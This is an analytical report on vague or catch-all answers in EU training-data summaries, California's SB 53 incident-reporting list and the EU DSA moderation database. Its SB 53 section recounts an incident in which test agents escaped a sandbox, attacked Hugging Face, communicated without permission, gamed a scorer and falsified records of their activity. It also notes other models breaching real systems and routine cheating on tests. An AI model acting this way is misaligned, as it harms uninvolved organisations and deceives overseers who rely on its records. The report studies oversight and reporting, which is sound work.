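*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template into 242 questions. Some concern a single fact, such as whether the company gave a contact address, and others concern the whole document, such as whether it is easy to find. An assessor scores each answer 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient) and multiplies the result by a weight from 1 to 25. Questions that don't apply to a model are excluded. The points are then converted into two scores, each a percentage of the maximum. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether people can find it, understand it and act on it.

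The researchers set the weights by their own judgement of how important each fact is and how much its absence would matter. The four questions about the domain list have the highest weight, 25 each, and the four about the narrative under "other" have 17 each. On their site's *Methodology* page (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz acknowledge that their choice of weights is subjective and describe it as accepted practice. Someone who cared mainly about personal data would probably choose different weights and might rank the companies differently.

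Two other choices affect the grades. The researchers count the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteer more, so a company that does only what the law requires loses points. They also presume that an answer is correct unless something in the document contradicts it, so a sentence that nobody can check earns full marks for correctness. They have little alternative, because it is extremely hard to verify a description of training data by examining only the finished model, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

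In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers, plus a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
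| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document had whole sections missing. Where Microsoft should have stated whether it used public data, it wrote "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which fills the field without answering the question. But Microsoft had not labelled the document as its official summary, and because it released Phi-4 in December 2024, it had until August 2027 to publish one. The low score reflects how little the document contained and does not show that Microsoft had broken the law.

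A developer with simple data sources can get a high transparency score with a short document. Apertus scored 100 percent under every data heading, but for private, crawled and user data the researchers had little to grade beyond a yes-or-no answer. Bria also scored 100 percent under every data heading, but it trained only on licensed data, about which companies have to disclose very little. Developers that crawl the web, buy private datasets and train on customers' chats have far more to explain, and so more chances to lose points.

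### The count in December 2026

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, runs a public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), that uses the same method. In early December the tracker listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that the lab thought needed a summary but didn't appear to have one. The lab calls this second list preliminary, and a company may disagree about whether a model needs its own summary.

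For transparency, 15 of the 64 graded summaries got a grade in the A or B range, 46 got a C+ or C, and three got a D+ or D. Grades for usefulness were lower, with 27 summaries at D+ or below. Small developers and publicly backed European projects hold most of the top places. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta got higher than a C+ on either measure, and every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ for usefulness.

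The number of summaries has grown quickly since enforcement began. The lab had found only 39 when it posted *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) on 7 August. MiniMax was then the only Chinese company among them, but the lab has since found summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

Some companies publish summaries for only part of a model family. OpenAI has one for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab found none for the related models Sol and Terra. This may be legal if the models share a base, though the lab was unsure. Google uses one document for a family of models, so readers can't tell which data went into which model. OpenAI states that its summary for GPT-6 Astra also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", although it can't know what data those releases will use. If further training makes the summary out of date, OpenAI must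 update it within six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

The EU also has no central register of the summaries, so readers have to find them on their own. OpenAI links to its summaries from a help page about the AI Act, not from its model documentation. The lab's researchers found some companies' summaries almost by accident.

### Where the vague answers are

The tracker scores each part of the form separately. These are the January transparency scores for Apertus and Phi-4, and those for two large commercial models, taken from AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

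| Part of the template | Apertus | Phi-4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% | 50% | 36% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% | 35% | 35% |
| Crawled data | 100% | 0% | 73% | 65% |
| User data | 100% | 0% | 74% | 45% |
| Synthetic and other data | 100% | 9% | 93% | 51% |
| Copyright opt-outs and illegal content | 100% | 52% | 90% | 90% |

The row that includes "other" has the highest scores for GPT-5.5 and is in the middle for Claude Opus 5. It should have the lowest scores if companies were using "other" to hide information. Both companies scored worst on private datasets and also scored badly on public ones.

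The lab grades synthetic and other data together, which makes it hard to see how companies did on "other" alone. But readers can separate the clarity scores using the lab's published weights. Excluding one point for optional comments, four clarity questions on synthetic data are worth 12 points each and one on other sources is worth 17, for a total of 65. Claude Opus 5 scored 17 points (26.15 percent). Because assessors give only full marks, half marks or nothing, Anthropic must have got full marks for "other" and none for synthetic data. GPT-5.5 scored 59 points (90.77 percent), which also requires full marks for "other".

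This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "other" field scores well partly by requiring so little of companies. Its clarity question covers only whether the company kept to relevant information, and a single sentence can do that. On completeness, the same kind of calculation suggests that OpenAI again got full marks for "other" and Anthropic got half.

In August the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, even though the template requires a list. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated September, still gives only types of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists types of site, then adds that the company included "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". These look like domain names,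 but a newspaper publisher can't tell from them whether Anthropic crawled its site. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary that would help settle the dispute.

The transparency scores for crawled data, 73 and 65 percent, obscure this gap because both companies named their crawlers and described the crawlers' behavior. Both companies scored 24 percent on usefulness for this section.

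In the section on public datasets, most providers named Common Crawl but not the version they used. Common Crawl releases new collections periodically, so without the version nobody can look up which pages a company might have trained on. The template doesn't explicitly require a version number, but it does require a link to the dataset, and a link to the right collection would identify the version.

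For private datasets that are not publicly known, companies may withhold the name but should describe the content type and languages. OpenAI wrote that its data spans "a diverse set of domains and contexts" and complies with the law. It used the same wording in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2*, changing only the model's name. Anthropic's private datasets cover "diverse domains and content types". A reader can't tell from either description whether the data is medical records, novels or computer code.

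In the field for synthetic data, companies must name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate training data. OpenAI listed "GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4". The list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete, but a reader can look up those three models. Anthropic wrote that its data came from "speech to text models, large language models (LLM), and vision-language models (VLM)", a vague answer that would fit almost any AI company.

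Hedged wording causes a similar problem. OpenAI wrote that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filters and keyword rules, so readers can't be sure that it used any particular one. The lab found the same hedging in Microsoft's summaries. It also reported that the illegal-content field in xAI's summary for Grok mentioned no measures against child sexual abuse material.

### An extra box and an odd date

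OpenAI also added its own residual category. Companies must state, yes or no, whether they have signed commercial licensing agreements with copyright holders. In its GPT-6 Astra summary, OpenAI added a third box, "Other (see below)", and ticked it. In a comment below, it said it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include rights to display partners' content or access to material that isn't public.

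OpenAI may have avoided a plain "yes" because it could look like an admission that training on copyrighted work requires a licence, which AI companies dispute in court. OpenAI doesn't give that reason, and its explanation tells readers more than a tick would. But anyone trying to count how many companies license their data now has to decide what "other" means, which a yes-or-no question was meant to prevent.

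Even an answer in a date field can be unclear. OpenAI gives the period in which it crawled data as "approximately March 2013 – May 2026", but it was founded in December 2015. It may have included older data that someone else collected, or given the dates of the pages instead of the dates of the crawl. A copyright holder would need to know which explanation is right to work out when OpenAI's crawler might have visited.

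### Why the answers are vague

Anthropic's answer under "other" reads in full: "A portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts." It belongs there, because the Commission gives digitised print as an example of an "other" source. It doesn't give the number of texts, their languages or the kinds of publisher they came from. Authors and publishers would presumably like to know, but the template has no specific field for scanned books, so the omission is at least partly due to the form's design. OpenAI also used the heading correctly, for data that its vendors and "experienced professionals" had created.

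Confidentiality plausibly explains the thin answers on private datasets. Naming a supplier could help competitors, and the Commission allows companies to withhold names that aren't public. But confidentiality doesn't explain why companies leave out the languages or the type of content, which would reveal much less.

The missing domain lists are harder to excuse. The form has a specific place for them, a company that runs a crawler presumably knows which sites it used, and the names matter to every copyright holder who might have a claim. The Commission had already considered trade secrets when it chose the 10 percent rule. Companies could reasonably have been confused about the rule's scope at first, but OpenAI was still leaving out the names 13 months after the duty began, which looks more like a decision to withhold them than confusion about the rule. The omission is easy to see, though,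 by comparing the summary with the template.

### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, also requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary, but it lists the topics to cover without prescribing a format. Shen and colleagues compare the two laws. Under AB 2013, developers must cover the sources of their data and the purpose each serves, the number of data points, how they collected and cleaned the data, and whether they bought or licensed it. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data and whether the datasets contain personal information or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent.

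California's law is more direct on some of these points. A company using the EU template can describe a dataset without saying whether it contains copyrighted work, because the Commission lists copyright only as an example of what a description might include. But the EU's fixed headings make gaps visible. The Dublin researchers could report that nobody had listed domains because every summary should have a list in the same place. Without a standard form, a reader has to check each company's text against the law to notice a missing topic, and can't easily compare companies.

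Neither law gives individual copyright holders what they most need, a way to check whether a company used their work. Shen and colleagues describe a "specification gap" between the goals of such laws and the disclosures they require. A photographer who wants to know whether a company used her pictures learns little from a general description of the data. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a document or picture and get a yes or no. The EU's system for requests about unlisted domains comes closest, but it is voluntary and covers whole websites rather than individual works.

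xAI has sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Yet it has published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and Grok Voice Think Fast, to which the AI Accountability Lab gave a C and a C+ for transparency. A company can evidently complete the EU's form without revealing much, at least while nobody makes it fill in the harder fields.

### Company replies and EU enforcement

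Companies said little about the missing summaries at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) noted that the model cards for OpenAI's GPT-5, released five days after the duty began, and Google's Gemini 3, released that November, described training data only very briefly. Blankvoort and colleagues report that when the news site Euractiv asked in January 2026, Google and OpenAI replied that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. The researchers asked the four small developers they had graded to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team replied. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

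The AI Office can now demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the company used a particular book or song. It can therefore establish failures like the missing domain lists from the document alone. According to the lab's tracker, which cites Euractiv, the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied.

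## California's list of reportable AI incidents and the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

California's law on AI incidents, SB 53, has no catch-all category like the EU training-data template's heading for sources that fit nowhere else. It requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state, and they don't have to report any other kind. In July 2026, about six months after the law took effect, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. A state official later said that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

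### The four kinds of incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Kind of incident | What must have resulted |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
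| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | No harm, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The first item would not require a report of stolen weights, even those of the most capable model in the world, unless someone got hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that theft and loss of control are serious enough to report even when they cause no harm.

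New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so all three states have the same gap. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California allows 15 days from the day the developer discovers the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California requires the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

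### What the state and the public receive

California's law requires the reporting form to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Two of these are free-text fields. The law doesn't require fields for which model was involved, who was affected, how the company found out, or when it found out, even though the reporting deadline runs from that date. The US crash-reporting form has a field for how a company learned of a crash, but regulators still had to write to Tesla for the details. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, could ask for more than the legal minimum.

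The question about why the incident qualifies also discourages borderline reports, because a company whose event fits none of the four kinds cannot answer it.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain developers' reports through a records request, and the law's redaction rule doesn't apply to them because it covers only documents that developers publish.

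The public may eventually see an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. The Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's listing for this document, gives the legislature as the recipient and 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The summary covers only critical safety incidents, so a total of zero could mean either a quiet year or one in which AI models broke into several companies without injuring anyone.

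Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries might mention a worrying event, but they are about the company's assessment of its risks, and they are also confidential.

### The breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks turned off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but about 1,200 agents running on them made contact with one another, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents could already produce the test answers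 and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to get the answers. No physical injuries were reported, and OpenAI told legislators that it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

### Testing the breach against the list

Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with the list in July, when few details were public. They quickly ruled out the first three kinds of incident because the breach had caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm. But the legislature had foreseen this type of event, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach arguably involved both, but it was too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

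That leaves the fourth kind, which requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible, since the models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the models might just have used every available means to finish the task, and public accounts did not yet show whether they had tried to hide their actions.

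Wijk and colleagues supplied much of that missing evidence in August. They found that agents had put a lot of effort into ways of falsifying or deleting records of their own activity, and that roughly 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. All the falsification they found was small in scale, and its purpose was to fool the test's automated scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is different from subverting the company's monitoring, but the deception condition still looks easier to meet than it did in July.

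The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and commentators disagree about whether that exception applied. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, so the exception doesn't cover everything a model does during a test of hacking skill. KQED also described the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, a description that omits the fourth kind of incident.

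Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. The event must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and they think this breach is a long way from one that kills dozens of people. One could reasonably reply that risk can rise without anyone being hurt, and that an unsupervised attack on an uninvolved company is fairly direct evidence about the risk of such attacks. The law doesn't define how large an increase is "material". Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

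The state was more definite. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified on 10 August at a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked him whether the portal had received any reports. He gave no number, but said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold", without explaining which threshold he meant. Bauer-Kahan then listed several, including death or injury to 50 people and $1 billion in damage, but neither she nor Snow mentioned deception. The hearing's background paper, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left the deception clause out of its summary of the law.

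John Lindsay of OpenAI told the same hearing that he could not yet give a "categorical legal or policy classification" because the company was still investigating. The state had apparently reached a view before OpenAI did, and two weeks before the evidence on deception came out.

This timing illustrates a problem that Arnold and Llerena identified in the law. A company often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk without the kind of information a report is supposed to produce. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible. If the 15 days had started then, they would have ended on 4 August, while the outside researchers were still working. The law lets a company amend a report later, but the company must first decide that the incident qualifies.

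### How the facts came out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what followed. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility.

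Snow acknowledged at the hearing that the state knew about the breach, and about similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, through voluntary disclosure. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. One of the models was not a frontier model, according to Anthropic's witness, so SB 53 might not have applied regardless of what the model had done. The law encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents with such models.

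On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report. The company revealed that it had not known about the attack on Hugging Face until about a week later, and admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini noted that the report left out the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. The report also had none of the code from Hugging Face's own account.

OpenAI still disclosed far more than an SB 53 report would have required. Arnold and Llerena had listed questions that outsiders needed answered, such as how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI's report and an earlier conference talk answered both. California's four-item form requires neither answer. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under the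 law.

But OpenAI disclosed this breach after the victim had already gone public. It also confirmed its agents' attack on the German wiki only after Reuters had reported it. Arnold and Llerena also point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. The unravelling argument depends on readers thinking worse of the silent companies, which they can't do if they don't know that anything happened.

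### The outside investigation and its terms

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the breach: two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who was on contract to METR. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's own report. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned two days, but invited them back when they raised questions about gaps in the data, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

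The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and worked together, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. They left out several others:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly and planned the right fixes
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training

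OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been communicating without permission since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The noted redactions include some context on how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest and marked each paraphrase.

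Wijk and colleagues disclose that METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

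Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but had hardly addressed OpenAI's failures as an organisation. He thinks what OpenAI knew, and when, is still an open question. He objects mainly to the terms of the researchers' work, under which they agreed not to assess the company's response. A regulator with investigative powers could decide what to ask without OpenAI's agreement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation of the breach.

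### How other incident forms handle an event that doesn't fit

California's list is narrower than three other schemes for recording AI incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed one of them in 2025 as a common reporting framework.

| Scheme | What it covers | What happens to an event that fits no category |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | No "other" option, so the developer need not report it |
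| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The legal definition has no "other" option, so the filer must show that one of the listed harms occurred |
| OECD framework | Incidents that caused harm and "hazards" that plausibly could | A final section takes other information, which the filer adds as free text |
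| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms involving AI | The submitter describes the event and need not classify it; one set of labels applied later includes "Other" |

The EU's definition is also a closed list, but it is broader than California's. It doesn't require dozens of deaths, and its inclusion of harm to fundamental rights or property could cover many events that injure nobody. The EU's Code of Practice also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so a company that had signed it would have had a more obvious category for an event like the July breach. Reports under the Code are also meant to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which should make them harder to fill with a vague sentence.

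The hazard category is the OECD framework's most useful feature for reporting a new kind of failure, because a filer only has to show that harm was plausible, not that it occurred. Seven of the framework's 29 criteria are mandatory, so someone who uses the free-text section at the end must still answer the same basic questions as everyone else. The framework is voluntary, so developers don't have to file anything unless a government adopts it.

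The AI Incident Database is the most open of the four, since anyone can submit an event. Its "Other" label for who or what caused an incident covers both causes outside the named options and ambiguous cases, so a reader can't tell a new kind of cause from a lack of evidence. A bigger limitation is that the database relies on published reports. It could record the Hugging Face breach once the companies had announced it, but it can't make a company reveal a breach that nobody else has noticed.

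### Weighing missed events against unnecessary reports

The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow list in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This limit is sensible, because AI companies presumably deal with phishing emails and stolen laptops like any other business, and reports on each one would leave the office less time for the incidents that matter.

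In Snow's own account, no human attacker directed the July breach, and it was among the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into the live systems of uninvolved companies. Legislators can hardly be expected to describe each new kind of failure in advance, and this one fell outside California's list even though they had thought about autonomous cyberattacks.

The number of reports a broader rule would produce depends on what triggers it. Anthropic's three break-ins came from about 141,000 test records, and any agency could easily read three reports. Misbehaviour that stays inside a test is much more common. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. A category for any unexpected behaviour would therefore fill up quickly, and companies would probably file much of it in standard phrases. An open category limited to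 events that affect outsiders would produce far fewer reports, but it would miss early warnings such as the agents' unauthorised communication in May.

Officials can also ask a company to explain a vague report, but they can't ask about an event they have never heard of. For a form as short as California's, that seems a good reason to accept some unnecessary reports. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that the burden of reporting can be limited by requiring only a brief report for a wide range of events and keeping the more demanding reports for the narrow list. They would also let companies send a simple notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency.

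OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to have to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise the outsider's confidential information. This definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. It might not cover an attack that takes over a public website without exposing confidential information, and it would not cover unauthorised activity that stays inside the developer's own systems. Adding a fifth item modelled on the latest incident would still leave the list closed.

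Others have called for broader changes. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. In August 2026 the legislature approved SB 813, which would create a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). Such assessments might uncover problems that companies don't report, but they are separate from the list of incidents. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported that legislators questioned AI executives again in October. The following month *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concluded that California would need to ensure that the government receives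 enough information on serious incidents.

Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

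## The catch-all category in the EU's database of content moderation decisions

The EU's DSA Transparency Database is public and uses a single format, so outsiders can count its vague entries, which they can't do with California's confidential incident reports. It holds the statements of reasons that platforms must file under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, when they restrict a post, product listing or account. In August 2026 the European Commission reported that 365 platforms had filed 3.71 billion statements in the previous 180 days.

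Software made 42 percent of these decisions without human involvement. Platforms most often chose a catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

### Two fields that are easy to confuse

Each statement has 35 attributes, or fields. Platforms use them to record what they restricted, in which countries, from what date, and whether software detected the problem or made the decision. They don't submit the post or listing itself, for privacy reasons, so readers depend on the labels. Two of the required labels answer different questions:

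- The *ground* is the platform's basis for acting. It has two values, one for illegal content and one for content that breaks the platform's own terms.
- The *category* is the kind of problem, which the platform picks from a list.

A platform that deletes a racist post under its own rules would give its terms and conditions as the ground and "Illegal or harmful speech" as the category. Readers can then tell what kind of post was removed, even though the platform relied on its contract with the user and not on the law.

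Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, count 17 categories. Fourteen name a type of harm, such as "Self-harm" or "Scams and/or fraud", and three are residual. One is the catch-all for other violations of the platform's terms. Another is for complaints in which the person complaining did not specify what was illegal. The third is "Not captured by any high-level category", but the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the official guide to the form, omits it and lists only 16 categories. The difference hardly affects the study's results, because the third category appeared only 31 times among 6,225 labels.

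### What the 99.8 percent figure measures

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements that platforms filed between 19 and 28 November 2023. In 99.8 percent of them, a figure that papers on the database often quote, the platform gave its own terms as the ground for its decision. Only 261,458 statements cited the law, and two-thirds of those came from the shopping site AliExpress.

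This figure describes the ground given for moderation decisions, though Ranucci and colleagues treat it as the share of statements filed under the catch-all category. The two can differ widely. In late 2023, Pinterest based more than 99 percent of its statements on its own terms, yet the category it chose most often was "Pornography or sexualized content".

In the ground field, a platform that relies on its terms need not say whether the content was also illegal, though an optional field exists for this. Snapchat used the optional field to mark 28.9 percent of its statements based on terms in the second half of 2025, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). It was the only one of the eight large social media platforms in the study to use the field systematically. LinkedIn and Pinterest stated that when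 content breaks both the law and their rules, they file it under their rules. The database is therefore a poor guide to how much illegal content platforms remove.

### How often platforms chose the old catch-all

Until July 2025 the form had 14 categories, and its catch-all was called "Scope of platform service". It covered age limits, geographical and language requirements, goods a platform doesn't allow, and nudity. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements the same eight platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. Platforms could also add keywords to say more about the category, but half of them never did.

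| Platform | Statements (millions) | Most common category | Statements with a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 184.8 | Scope of platform service | None |
| Facebook | 79.1 | Scope of platform service | None |
| Pinterest | 60.3 | Pornography or sexualized content | 88%, mostly "adult sexual material" |
| YouTube | 19.3 | Scope of platform service | 83%, all "other" |
| Instagram | 8.1 | Scope of platform service | None |
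| Snapchat | 1.1 | No single one: scope of service, pornography and scams all common | 11%, mostly sexual abuse material |
| X | 0.5 | Pornography or sexualized content | 100%, of which 43% "other" |
| LinkedIn | 0.04 | Scope of platform service | None |

The catch-all was the most common category on five platforms, which together filed about 82 percent of the statements. The catch-all's share of all statements could be well below 82 percent, because a category can be the most common on a platform without covering most of its statements.

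YouTube used a catch-all keyword as well as a catch-all category. It explained that it had not finished matching its own rules to the EU's keywords, which is plausible because the form was only a few months old. Platforms also made little use of other optional fields. Only Pinterest and X added a second category, in fewer than 0.04 percent of their statements. None of the eight platforms recorded the language of the content, although they presumably know it, since they sell advertising by language. In the November 2023 sample, Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms left out the link to the relevant rule or law 99.9 percent of the time.

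Platforms also often chose "other" as the type of content, but not always for the same reason. More than half of Facebook's and Instagram's statements had this value, and all of those concerned accounts. The form had, and still has, no value for accounts, so "other" was accurate. Pinterest chose "other" for every statement. In the second half of 2025, it described 99.7 percent of these items as a "Pin", its name for a post. A Pin can be an image or a video, and the form has a value for each, so Pinterest could have been more specific.

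### Misleading answers in named options

Counting "other" entries would miss some misleading answers. Facebook and Instagram stated in their 2023 transparency reports, which summarise their moderation over a longer period, that software removed most violating content automatically. But in the database's first 100 days, neither platform marked any statement as fully automated, and nearly all their statements had the value "partially automated". Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci also found no statements marked as fully automated from either platform in late 2025.

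Meta, which owns both platforms, may count the staff who check its software's accuracy as human involvement. In their first study, the researchers argued that this should not count, because nobody reviews the individual decision. If they are right, Meta has been reporting fully automated decisions as partly human ones, and the Commission's figure of 42 percent is too low. X reported no automation in the first 100 days, even though it dated every decision to the day the content appeared and its own transparency report described extensive automation.

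### What platforms write in the free-text fields

Every statement must include a free-text account, of up to 5,000 characters, of the facts behind the decision. In the sample that Kaushal and colleagues studied, Facebook and Instagram used only two different sentences: "This content was determined to violate terms of use" and the same sentence with "account" in place of "content". TikTok wrote in 98.5 percent of its statements that it had acted on its own investigations, which a structured field already records. Google Shopping used the same standard paragraph in 99.5 percent of its statements. AliExpress gave more specific reasons, mostly in Chinese. For example, it told one seller that a product resembled another company's logo closely enough to confuse customers.

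A much smaller study suggests that such formulas are still common under the revised form. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, took one statement from each of 25 platforms, had a language model grade them and checked the grades. The free text in 18 statements did not explain why the item broke the rule, or in 24 under a stricter reading. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted that it copied the decision date into the field for the content's date so that it could upload the statement.

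The study covers 25 statements, 23 of them from a single day, so it can't establish a rate for the whole database. But the examples support Brandes's warning that "requiring a field produces an entry, not an answer". A good answer can be short, as when one platform wrote that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use.

### The revision of July 2025

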